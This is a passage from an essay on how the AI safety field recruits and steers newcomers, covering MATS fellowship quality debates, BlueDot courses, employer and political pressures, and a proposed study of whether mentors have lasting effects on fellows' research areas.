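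Newcomers from other fields could correct such errors because they haven't learned which assumptions not to question. An experienced statistician might help the field's experiments more than any mentor could help her. But she may soon leave if she first encounters the field through a forum whose core readings exceed half a million words. The 2023 post makes a similar point and calls on the older community to take newcomers' objections and ideas seriously.

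People inside the field answer that outsiders' standards take time to meet. Marius Hobbhahn points out that publishing even at a fast conference takes three months, which is a very long time in AI. But David Krueger also heard weaker excuses when he asked safety researchers why they avoided academic venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. More contact with newcomers would help with both problems.

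### Companies and governments have their own plans

Advice has little effect on someone whose employer wants something else. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A well-trained young safety researcher who joins the company may therefore learn to avoid the questions her mentors thought most important.

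Governments answer to voters and lobbyists, and people in the field disagree about whether a popular movement would help. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the field's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears that a popular movement would waste both and eventually drop extinction from its demands. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replies that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that organised groups of voters will decide what is in it.

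Their disagreement is partly about whether anyone can steer these newcomers at all. A commenter on the 2023 post suggested that the field would more often be one of several players than a guide. That seems a fairer description of what has happened since. The field can still do useful work, because a minister choosing between two policies may want to know which would reduce the risk. But this is ordinary political influence, and the field has to compete for it with much richer groups.

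### Can a course dilute the ideas?

Some people in the field think mass introductions have already done damage. Habryka claimed in late 2025 that the typical MATS fellow had become worse with each recent round, and that by the end, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. MATS staff disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings, coding scores and placements had all improved. Fellows did spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than before, which the staff thought was good.

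They may have been measuring different things. MATS could be getting better at finding engineers while attracting fewer people who have thought hard about catastrophe. Someone who took part in both 2023 and 2025 thought Habryka was partly right. In 2025 he met some fellows who seemed never to have considered the danger, though most were very worried about it. He also remembered having to take an introductory course before the 2023 round but not before the 2025 one.

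How much a newcomer's concern about AI risk matters depends on the job. A programmer can build good research tools without believing that AI will kill anyone. Habryka answered that people who don't care about the danger will sooner or later take the best-paid job, which is unlikely to be in safety. These people most need steering but are also the hardest to steer, because the usual arguments appeal to a concern they don't have.

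Another critic would rather look for a few exceptional thinkers than recruit many people, and suspects that anyone who needs a softened message will seldom think clearly about the problem. Someone who held eight retreats for about 60 people in 2022 and 2023 replied that he agreed the message shouldn't be watered down, since only two guests had really grasped the main ideas. But he still favoured explaining them widely, because picking out the best people is expensive and unreliable, and even very good ones may otherwise never hear the argument. This seems right, and it is a reason to improve the courses rather than abandon them. The retreat organiser had often asked BlueDot to correct its materials, and found the staff friendly and willing to make many of the changes.

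### Does steering change what people do?

Personal stories from people in the field suggest that it can. Aric Floyd came out of a 2022 workshop convinced that AI safety mattered but doubtful that theoretical research was the way to help. Experienced people encouraged him to try public communication, and he now presents the AI in Context videos. Ryan Kidd's interests moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then, after he read a book about existential risk, to AI. He credits a student group, the book and a workshop with most of what followed. Both men were already looking for a way to do good, so outreach seems to have changed their direction more than their motives. But Bergal chose these stories, and we rarely hear from people who took bad advice.

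MATS has also seen steering fail. It has repeatedly offered workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but fellows have shown much less interest in them than in its seminars. One observer suspects that fellows are too busy competing for extension funding. A mentor similarly complained that fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show others, even when he would rather they spent the time thinking. His solution was to select people who would be happy just to think, rather than to steer fellows toward it.

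Money and supervision probably steer people more effectively than teaching does. When MATS took on fewer interpretability mentors, fewer fellows could work on interpretability, whatever they had read beforehand. This changed what fellows did for three months, but it doesn't show what they do three years later, or whether people who wanted to study interpretability went elsewhere.

MATS may already have the data to test whether a mentor has a lasting effect on what people work on. Applicants can apply to several mentors, and each mentor ranks them, so some applicants must have ranked near the top for two mentors in different areas. MATS could find pairs of applicants who ranked highly with the same two mentors but went to different ones, and check what they work on now. If those who had an AI policy mentor are still in policy, and those who had an interpretability mentor still do interpretability,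 the choice of mentor probably had a lasting effect. The comparison would be most convincing where the mentors' rankings, rather than the applicants' preferences, decided who went where.
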